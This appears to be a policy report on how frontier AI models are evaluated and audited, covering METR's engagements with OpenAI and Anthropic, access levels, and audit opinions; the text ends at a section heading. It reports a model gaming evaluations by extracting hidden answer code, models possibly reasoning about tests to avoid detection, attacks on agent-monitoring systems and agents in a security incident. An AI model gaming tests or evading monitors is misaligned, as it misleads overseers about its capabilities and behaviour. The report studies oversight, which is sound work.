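# Who audits frontier AI models, and how public institutions certify the results

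## Who does what: developers, evaluators, auditors, public institutes and regulators

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at a given time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. A few companies build them and publish claims about them, for example that a new model gives no useful help to a terrorist, or that its safeguards hold up against determined users. Most of the evidence for these claims stays inside the company. Before a government can rely on such a claim, someone outside the company has to test the model or check the company's conduct, and someone else has to vouch for the people who did so.

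Legislators have begun to require parts of this work, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified outside evaluators test their models. An evaluator finds out what a model can do, while an auditor checks whether a company did what it claimed or what a rule requires, so a developer could pass one check and fail the other.

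Developers also test their own models, with better access than any outsider has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust the results. A company may lack the expertise to foresee every risk its model poses to others, and its commercial interest in finding the model ready puts safety staff under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), points out that a company that designs its own tests can also pick the ones likely to come out well and keep quiet about the rest. Bogen still sees value in internal testing, because insiders know the system best and their records give outsiders something to check.

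### The five roles

| Role | Receives | Produces | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (in European law, "provider") | Legal duties; findings from outside assessors | The model; a safety framework, meaning its published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks; claims about the model | Regulators, courts, customers |
| Evaluator | Access to the model | A report of what the model did under test | Whoever commissioned the test, often the developer |
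| Auditor | The developer's claims and records, interviews with staff, and a criterion to judge them against | A signed opinion | Its client, the people who rely on the opinion, and any body that licensed it |
| Public institute | Early or privileged access to models, usually by agreement | Test results, methods, technical advice | The government department above it |
| Regulator | Developers' filings, assessors' reports, and answers it has the power to demand | Binding decisions, such as orders, penalties and restrictions | The legislature and the courts |

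The roles are at very different stages of development. Evaluators are busy, but most have little access. Charnock and colleagues describe evaluations that consist largely of sending a model questions through an API, the programming interface that customers also use. Auditors in the full sense hardly exist. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside checks that draw on deep access to non-public information, and wrote in January 2026 that nobody was doing this yet. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit can give.

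The best-known public institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, both have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. The institutes did this without relying on any power to compel developers. Bogen rates the US institute's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as only moderately independent, because the parties kept the terms private.

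Brundage and colleagues argue that governments should not do the auditing themselves. In their view, public agencies struggle to recruit enough specialists and to keep up with the technology, and a state that both regulates and audits would hold too much power over AI. They want private firms to carry out audits while governments set minimum requirements for independence and competence, supervise the auditors and punish negligent work. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models or sell assurance, so they have a stake in private auditing. Their argument about staffing is still serious, and financial auditing already divides the work this way.

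One organisation can fill several roles, so it is safer to assign a role to each piece of work than to the organisation. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research group, tests models for developers, though Bogen notes its warning that its evaluations for AI companies do not amount to meaningful oversight. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, a review that Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at their lowest level. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. The UK institute is an evaluator whenever it tests a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic acted as evaluators when they assessed each other's systems.

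### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

Manufacturers, laboratories and trade officials settled most of the terms for this work long before frontier models existed. They call the field conformity assessment, which means showing that a product, process, organisation or claim meets stated requirements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, gives the current definitions. The work follows a fixed order. Someone gathers evidence, then someone reviews it and decides whether it shows that the requirements are met. If it does, someone issues a statement saying so, which the standard calls an attestation.

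Three ways of gathering evidence matter here:

- Testing determines a characteristic of the object by a set procedure, such as the pressure at which a pipe bursts. This is the nearest match for what AI researchers call evaluation.
- Inspection means examining an object and judging it against requirements, with professional judgement where the requirements are general. A security engineer who examines the data centre that stores a model would be inspecting it.
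- An audit collects information and weighs it objectively against requirements that were fixed beforehand. Without a criterion there can be no audit.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds that testing and inspection do not include attestation. A laboratory report is evidence that someone else may use to support a statement of conformity.

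The name of the statement depends on who makes it and what it is about. A declaration is a supplier's attestation about its own product. Certification is an attestation by an independent third party. Accreditation is a third-party attestation that an assessing body is competent to carry out specific tasks. A licence is a public authority's legal permission to do work that the law otherwise forbids, not a technical finding. A government may make accreditation a condition of a licence, but neither implies the other.

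AI policy has borrowed these words without their definitions. Bogen finds that people use auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably, and this confusion causes practical problems. In red-teaming, for example, testers attack a system to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes to discover unforeseen harms and sometimes to measure whether a particular safeguard holds. Discovering harms calls for a broad mix of people who can explore freely, while measuring a safeguard calls for specialists who follow a protocol. A law that required only "red-teaming" could lead to either kind of test. Terms also vary in older fields. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, observe that some US agencies keep their own terms to match their statutes or the habits of their industries.

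Definitions conflict most over the word "party". Under the ISO/IEC standard, a first party provides the object under assessment or is that object, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who acts for the provider and under its control still counts as a first party. Bogen describes another convention, common in writing about AI audits, in which a second party is any reviewer who has a contract with the company under review. An audit by someone the developer pays but does not control is second-party under this convention, but can be third-party under the standard. If the developer controls the auditor, the standard treats the audit as first-party. A statute that uses the phrase "independent third party" therefore leaves it largely unclear who qualifies unless it also defines independence.

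Regulators also fit poorly into the scheme. The standard lists those who protect consumers and the public interest among its examples of second parties, but has no term for second-party attestation. The matrix in Standards Portal's *conformity assessment approaches* marks certification as not applicable to second parties. On a strict reading, such a regulator cannot certify anything. Yet Carnahan and Phelps describe federal and state certification programmes for things ranging from meat to amusement rides. Governments do certify in the ordinary sense of the word, so the strict vocabulary is a poor guide to what a legislature means by "certify".

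### Three acts called certifying

A headline such as "government to certify AI audits" could describe three different acts.

An auditor may sign its own report, committing itself to a conclusion about a particular developer. Nobody else has endorsed that conclusion, so it is more clearly called an "audit opinion."

A public or professional body may qualify an auditor through registration, designation, licensing or accreditation. The body has reviewed the auditor's staff, methods and conflicts of interest, but may never have read the audit report that a regulator holds. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would introduce this kind of qualification by licensing private assessors, which it calls independent verification organizations.

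A public body can also certify a result, which means examining one auditor's finding about one model or developer and formally confirming it. This demands far more than certifying that an auditor is qualified, because the body must have enough access and skill to notice when the auditor is wrong. An auditor's qualifications do not settle whether a finding is correct.

The glossary in Carnahan and Phelps's primer also distinguishes recognising a result, which means acknowledging that it is valid, from accepting it, which means using it. A regulator can accept an audit report, by filing it and letting the developer proceed, without recognising it as valid.

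### One claim through the chain

Suppose a developer states, "This model does not materially help a novice make a biological weapon." The developer, documents and figures that follow are invented.

Under the developer's safety framework, a model gives material help if it raises novices' success rate on laboratory tasks by ten percentage points or more. The company's staff run the test with harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, giving some novices the model and others only a web search. They find a smaller gain and publish the claim that the model does not give material help. In the standard vocabulary, this claim is a declaration. Readers cannot tell from it whether the company tried other tests and dropped them. They also cannot tell whether the gain was small because the model lacks the knowledge or because it refused to share it, which matters because users find ways around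 refusals.

An outside evaluator then recruits 200 novices and splits them evenly into two groups. With the model, 27 of 100 succeed, compared with 22 of 100 with web search alone. The measured gain is five percentage points, well under the limit of ten. But with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 7 to plus 17 points, so the true gain could be well above ten. More participants would narrow the interval but would not show that success on the stand-in tasks predicts success with a real weapon. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The evaluator reports the results without judging whether they are good enough.

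The auditor considers that question only against the criterion. It confirms that the evaluator tested the same version that the developer released, reads the internal records, interviews staff and compares the result with the framework. If the framework's limit applies to the measured gain without the margin of error, five points is a pass. The auditor can then sign a favourable opinion in good faith even though the true gain could be seventeen points. Its opinion is that the developer followed its own rule and reported the outcome accurately. The auditor does not judge whether ten points was a sensible limit, or whether the framework should have accounted for the margin of error, unless its mandate covers the adequacy of the framework.

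ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about past events or existing results is true, from validation, which confirms only that a claim about a future use is plausible. The auditor can verify that 27 people succeeded, but anyone assessing a claim about what strangers will manage with the model next year can confirm at most that it is plausible.

Next, a public institute repeats part of the experiment. It may have information about real weapons that private evaluators cannot lawfully hold, so it may be better able to judge whether the stand-in tasks are the right ones. If it obtains a similar gain and formally confirms the auditor's finding, it has certified the result, which makes an error or fraud by the auditor much less likely. The certification covers the version the institute tested, as it was on the test date. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software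 around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the ISO/IEC standard, an attestation like this gives no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself, so any legal effect has to come from a statute or a contract.

Finally, the regulator decides what to do. It may leave the model on the market, order a larger trial because of the upper figure of seventeen points, or restrict the model to vetted users, if the law gives it those powers. Where the law requires permission before release, the decision is a market approval. Elsewhere the regulator may take no action, but outsiders cannot infer that it believed the claim, because it may have lacked the staff to read the file or the legal grounds to intervene. It could also block a model because of a cyberattack risk that none of the four documents addressed, even if the biological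 claim was sound.

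## How outside evaluators test a model and what they are allowed to see

An outside evaluator's report is usually the first evidence about a frontier model that doesn't come from its developer. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry association, describes third-party assessment as a young field with too few groups that can do rigorous and secure work.

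Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model deceives the people in charge of it. SecureBio tests whether models can help with biological weapons and whether safeguards prevent this. Irregular, a security company, tests models' hacking skills, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Redwood Research works on keeping untrustworthy models under control, and Goodfire tries to read models' internal activity.

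Their funding differs too. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts extensive free use of their models. Its donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and the European AI Office pays it for technical assistance. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. Both organisations publish their own reports, so readers need not rely on the summary in a developer's launch documents.

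METR mostly tests models whose developers cooperate. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and developers took part in twelve of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the field as a whole, with language models playing some of the organisations, such as developers and funders. It does not count who actually tests, funds or publishes, and it treats its results as hypotheses. When an evaluator in the simulation kept its test questions secret, so that developers could not tailor their models to them, the gap between test scores and user satisfaction narrowed on most benchmarks and widened on a few. Real evaluators already take this precaution. SecureBio keeps some tasks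 entirely private, compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the rest, and gives developers only summary figures.

### One engagement, from contract to publication

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) published the terms of the engagement along with the results.

The developer and the outside assessor first need to agree on what the assessment is for. The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes. In a confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing their design. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies its own methods. In supplementation, it lends the developer skills or staff. Rerunning a test can expose scoring errors, but the assessor needs the exact prompts and almost the same version of the model, and even then the model's answers vary from run to run. METR used its own tests on GPT-5.6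 Sol to find out whether the model could fully automate AI research and whether it had reached the level that OpenAI's safety framework calls "Critical" for AI self-improvement. METR put less effort into testing alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developer intends, because it thinks current models' limited capability does more than their alignment to reduce risk.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication. Such agreements also require an evaluator to withhold information from some of its own staff. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which model it is, and they refer to it by a codename.

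OpenAI then gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, a name that suggests the company had removed its guardrails. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working on a problem. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide for setting up its Codex agent software.

Evaluators next try to draw out the model's best performance, a step they call elicitation. A model may fail because it lacks an ability, or because the evaluator gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Performance also depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that lets a model take actions and see their results. A weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look harmless. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, it had little time and used only simple scaffolds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner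 says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

Scoring was the hardest part of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol test. METR measures a model's "time horizon," the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, in hours of work for a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

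| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range the tasks measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, though all three came from the same runs of the same model. METR considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company being assessed.

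OpenAI reviewed the draft before publication. Both sides informally understood that OpenAI would check for confidential material and would not judge the conclusions, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But the contract gave OpenAI the right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR repeated its usual warning that such work is not formal oversight, and in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything.

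### What a null result proves

Evaluators often report that a model failed every attempt at a dangerous task. How reassuring this is depends first on the number of attempts.

Suppose the model's true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher success rate would produce such a run of failures less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives:

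*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is 9.5% after 30 failures in 30 attempts and 1.0% after 300 failures in 300 attempts. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answers. By that rule, an evaluator would need about 3,000 straight failures to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

A bound of 1% may still be too high. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a user who can try a hundred times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Whether this matters depends on the task. Someone looking for a way into a computer network may be able to check each attempt easily, while someone following a laboratory procedure may waste weeks on a wrong answer.

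The calculation is also invalid if the attempts are not independent. An evaluator might reach 300 attempts by running ten tasks thirty times each. If the model always fails or always succeeds at a given task, the repeats add no information about other tasks. The evaluator then has only ten observations, and the upper bound on the share of similar tasks the model can do is 26%.

Even a very large number of failures is evidence only about the system and procedure tested, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out in the programme of its working group on biological evaluations (NTI 2026). The system includes the prompts, settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards around the model, and the procedure includes the tasks and the evaluator's access. The formula also assumes that the model tries as hard in a test as it would in use. Evaluators cannot take this for granted, because METR saw GPT-5.6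 Sol reason at length about its test environment.

### Grades of access

The conclusions evaluators can draw depend on the kind of access they have. With more access, they can find a dangerous ability that a shallow test missed, or learn that an alarming score came from a flaw in the test.

| Access | What the assessor can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product as released | What an ordinary user could get from it in the time available | Whether the model lacks an ability or merely refuses to use it |
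| Queries to a version without safeguards | What the model could do if a user got round the safeguards | How hard it is to get round them |
| Reasoning records | Whether the model cheated, suspected a test or held back | Whether the written reasoning reflects everything that drove its behaviour |
| Weights, the numbers that training sets | How the model behaves after further training, and what happens inside it | How the developer uses, monitors and protects it |
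| Documents and staff | How the developer tested the model and reached its decisions | Whether the documents are complete and the staff candid |

Access to a model's weights is separate from access to the developer's internal information. An evaluator can download DeepSeek's weights and retrain the model to stop refusing requests without knowing anything about how DeepSeek tested it, and an assessor can read a company's internal risk analysis without having the weights.

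Reasoning records are useful only while models write down what they are doing. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models against their chain of thought, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as mildly good news because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. By the same reasoning, a later model that misbehaved less in tests might be better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. METR believes that a conventional pre-release test cannot determine which is true, because the evidence is in the company's internal systems.

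An assessor with access to documents can examine the developer's argument as well as its model. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic risk report which argued that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk from automated research. Anthropic shared non-public material for the review. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers can see how METR judged the report as first received.

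To answer some questions, evaluators need access to the systems in which a company runs its models. In October 2026 METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR has also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, which evaluators could not measure by sending questions to a model.

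Besides wishing to avoid bad news, companies have a security reason to limit access, because an evaluator that holds trade secrets or an unreleased model becomes a target for thieves. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

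### METR's August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents were involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' access in unusual detail.

Two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee under contract to METR spent six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days, from 29 to 31 July. After the team raised questions about the data, the company invited it back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, when OpenAI supplied fuller records. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including their raw reasoning, and its staff answered questions.

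OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check. The investigation could therefore establish a good deal about what happened in those weeks, but little about whether OpenAI had responded well.

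OpenAI also had extensive control over what the public could read. The parties agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms, but that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty into the public version, with paraphrases for some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the text. Readers can use this statement to judge whether the redactions matter, but they have to trust METR that it is accurate.

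METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used the credits to hand much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the team sometimes noticed only much later. METR found no case of the agents lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. With more days on site, people could have checked more of this work. METR judged that it could not have done an investigation on this scale in the available time without AI help.

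METR listed other limits. It estimated that its records covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign otherwise, but three visitors could not search the company's systems to confirm this.

OpenAI commented on METR's drafts, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR acknowledged that it relies on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These concerns affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

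METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Training data matters because the causes of a model's behaviour may lie in what it learned months earlier, which transcripts don't show.

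### Four companies in one report

METR had already tried a broader arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which assessed the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR, describes the work as a pilot that required negotiated agreements.

The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and review non-public evidence about how well the companies could control their agents. METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose in the public report, but none had editorial control.

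Under this division, METR can state a worrying conclusion in its own words, but a company can withhold the evidence that would persuade a sceptical reader. Assessing several companies has one advantage over assessing a single company, because an assessor that has seen four sets of controls can recognise when one is unusually weak. Readers can make the same comparison only if all four companies release similar evidence.

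### Employee-level access

A company's employees know which tests it dropped and which documents an outsider should ask for. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to its internal systems. An assessor with this access can look for evidence that the company didn't think to offer.

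OpenAI has moved in the same direction, though less far. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a separate White House accord.

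Even with access to a company's systems, an assessor may learn very little from employees who are unsure what the company allows them to say. A contract could reduce this problem by stating what employees may tell an assessor and protecting those who stay within the rules.

### Minimum conditions and reporting rules

Since evaluators depend on invitations, a developer can shop around for the one with the fewest demands. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, drew up a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent work. Dave and colleagues summarise its subjects as access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. SecureBio helped to write the standard and explains how it meets the conditions in practice:

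- **Access and resources.** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer plans to release, and asks for another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited for a sound assessment, its public report has to state this.
- **Conflicts of interest.** It accepts no money that depends on the findings and lets no developer control its research. It discloses any funding.
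- **Analytic autonomy.** It chooses the methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information.
- **Methods and results.** It discloses the tests, tools and settings it used, which versions of the model it had, and for how long.
- **Sensitive information.** It withholds details that could help someone cause harm, as well as protected intellectual property. Developers may not redact a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

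METR's August investigation meets some of these conditions better than others. METR disclosed its funding, its access and the effect of the redactions. But OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, not only trade secrets, and the published terms did not bar it from removing embarrassing facts. AEF-1 binds only the evaluators that adopt it. Unless developers or legislators require the standard, an evaluator that refuses bad terms may lose the work to another.

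Readers often cannot tell how an evaluator obtained its results, and reporting rules address this problem. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of facts to accompany every evaluation, drawn from 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. A card identifies the assessors and their expertise, what they tested and how, and what access and resources they had. It also states who chose and paid the assessors, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. The assessors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations throughout.

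Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and early 2025, on how fully they disclosed each item, from zero (no disclosure) to two (a comprehensive account). The average was 1.25 for what the assessors tested, 1.15 for how they tested it, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Outside assessors did no better than developers on integrity. All seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the government institutes scored zero, and the only three reports to score above zero came from Cohere and Google. The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a poor test described frankly could score well. The sample also predates METR's 2026 reports, which set out contracts, credits and redactions in detail that would have been unusual among the 20.

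*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should report about chemical and biological tests, including how the results influenced its decisions. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry, ISED, asks evaluators to explain why they built a test and which settings its results apply to. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links public institutes from nine countries and the European Union, issued guidance for third-party evaluators.

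Staufer and colleagues compared 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, and found that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation rigorously. Under such a framework, an evaluator with only a few days of API access could publish the same reassuring statement as one that had spent months inside the company, and readers could not tell the two apart.

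## What an auditor checks and what an audit opinion says

An evaluator can stop at reporting that a model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks, but an auditor has to decide whether that result and the company's response to it meet a stated rule. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes rules for this kind of judgement, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers subjects other than past financial results.

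The auditor first identifies the criteria, then gathers enough evidence of sufficient quality to support a conclusion. It must weigh evidence that contradicts the company's account as well as evidence that supports it. The signed and dated written report names the criteria, summarises the work and describes any significant limits on measurement. The auditor also keeps a file detailed enough for an experienced colleague with no connection to the job to understand what the auditor did and why.

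An audit can be an "attestation engagement", in which the developer assesses itself and the auditor checks that assessment for material errors, or a "direct engagement", in which the auditor assesses the developer.

### Compliance and adequacy

An audit of a safety framework can check compliance (whether the developer did what its framework promised), adequacy (whether keeping those promises would reduce the risk enough), or both. A developer can pass on compliance and still fail on adequacy.

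Suppose a developer's framework requires staff to give the model 40 hacking tasks before each public release, with an hour for each, and requires the company to add stricter safeguards if the model completes 20 or more. The model completes 12, so the company releases it without the stricter safeguards. If an auditor confirms that staff tested the right version, scored it correctly and obtained the required sign-off, the developer has complied with its framework.

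A reviewer of adequacy then gives the same model 24 hours for each task, as a serious attacker easily could, and the model completes 31. The reviewer also notices that the rule applies only to public releases, although employees had used the model internally for two months before anyone tested it. The framework is therefore inadequate, even though the developer complied with it.

Another company might promise eight weeks of outside testing, get clear results early and release its model after seven. It would have broken its framework, but its model may well be the safer of the two. If auditors judge only compliance, companies have a reason to promise less.

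Compliance is still worth checking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for reviews of compliance alone because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. These reviews are also easier to do, because the company has already written the criterion they check against.

An auditor needs criteria from outside the company's own policies to judge whether those policies are adequate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use regulations and industry best practice alongside the company's policies. They acknowledge that no generally accepted set of criteria is detailed enough yet, and that existing regulations mostly require a company to have some kind of safety policy without specifying how good it must be. They mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain fields and let private institutions find efficient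 ways to stay below it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also differ in how thoroughly they check. In established practice, they offer one of two levels of assurance, and the wording of their conclusion shows which one.

With reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the developer followed its framework in all material respects." With limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk of being wrong and reports only whether it came across a problem: "Nothing we saw leads us to believe that the developer departed from its framework."

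In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor may rely more on questioning staff, do less testing of whether controls work, and examine fewer items than in a reasonable assurance engagement. The IAASB requires the report to state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have provided. Limited assurance can range from barely more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable, so readers need the summary of the work to judge how much assurance the report provides. Auditors don't ordinarily put a number on either level.

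One report can contain separate conclusions with different levels of assurance. For example, an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer published every document it had promised, but only limited assurance that staff followed the security rules.

### What each opinion would say

A favourable opinion is called "unqualified", or "unmodified" in the IAASB's terms. The auditor modifies its opinion if it finds a material problem, or if it cannot get enough evidence and the gap could be material. The type of modification depends on whether the problem is also "pervasive". IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of the rule for financial audits, defines effects as pervasive if they spread beyond particular items, could represent a substantial proportion of the accounts, or are fundamental to readers' understanding of a disclosure.

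No one has settled how to apply the distinction between confined and pervasive problems to AI safety. A missed security review for one minor model could reasonably count as confined, and a release procedure that managers routinely bypass could count as pervasive. The table applies the financial audit categories to a safety framework, using invented wording.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | On compliance | On adequacy |
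|---|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | Enough evidence and no material problem | "The developer followed its framework in all material respects." | "The framework meets the named standard in all material respects." |
| Qualified | A material problem or gap in the evidence, but not a pervasive one | "Except for one release that skipped a security review, the developer followed its framework." | "Except for its lack of rules on internal use, the framework meets the standard." |
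| Adverse | Material and pervasive problems | "The developer did not follow its framework." | "The framework does not meet the standard, even if the developer follows it fully." |
| Disclaimer | Too little evidence, with possible effects that are material and pervasive | "We cannot give an opinion, because we did not see the test records for most models." | "We cannot give an opinion, because we did not see the reasoning behind the limits." |

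When an auditor cannot get the evidence it needs, it issues either a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, according to a summary table from AUASB, the Australian standards board. A developer that withholds records therefore does not receive an adverse opinion for doing so. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. They cite the financial rules as precedent, but an auditor following those rules would report the missing evidence without concluding that it was unfavorable.

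Most published audit opinions will probably be favourable. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with companies, so companies could fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but a reader who sees only the final opinion will not know how much had to be fixed.

### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which auditors get deep access to non-public information. They use it to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards.

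The proposal covers four areas of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud.
- **Unintended system behaviour**, from an AI agent that deletes critical files to a model that escapes human control.
- **Information security**, including theft of a model's weights or of users' data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

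Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except those that did little harm and those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents. The list leaves out slower changes to society, such as the loss of skills as people hand more thinking to AI, because these harms are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

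Within these areas, they want auditors to examine the company as a whole. An audit can reach a correct conclusion about one model and still give a false impression of the company, a mistake they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The model stays the same, but the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter after the audit.
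- Each component is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that chains many actions together.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the product's safeguards.

Auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing could point to a model the company hasn't disclosed. Governance covers who makes decisions, who wrote the documents the auditors read, and what incentives they had.

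The argument for auditing the whole company is convincing, but a broad audit takes more time and staff. A small team with a few weeks may learn more from examining one model closely than from looking briefly at the whole company. Brundage and colleagues accept a narrower audit, provided that the auditor states clearly in the report how much of the company they did not examine.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

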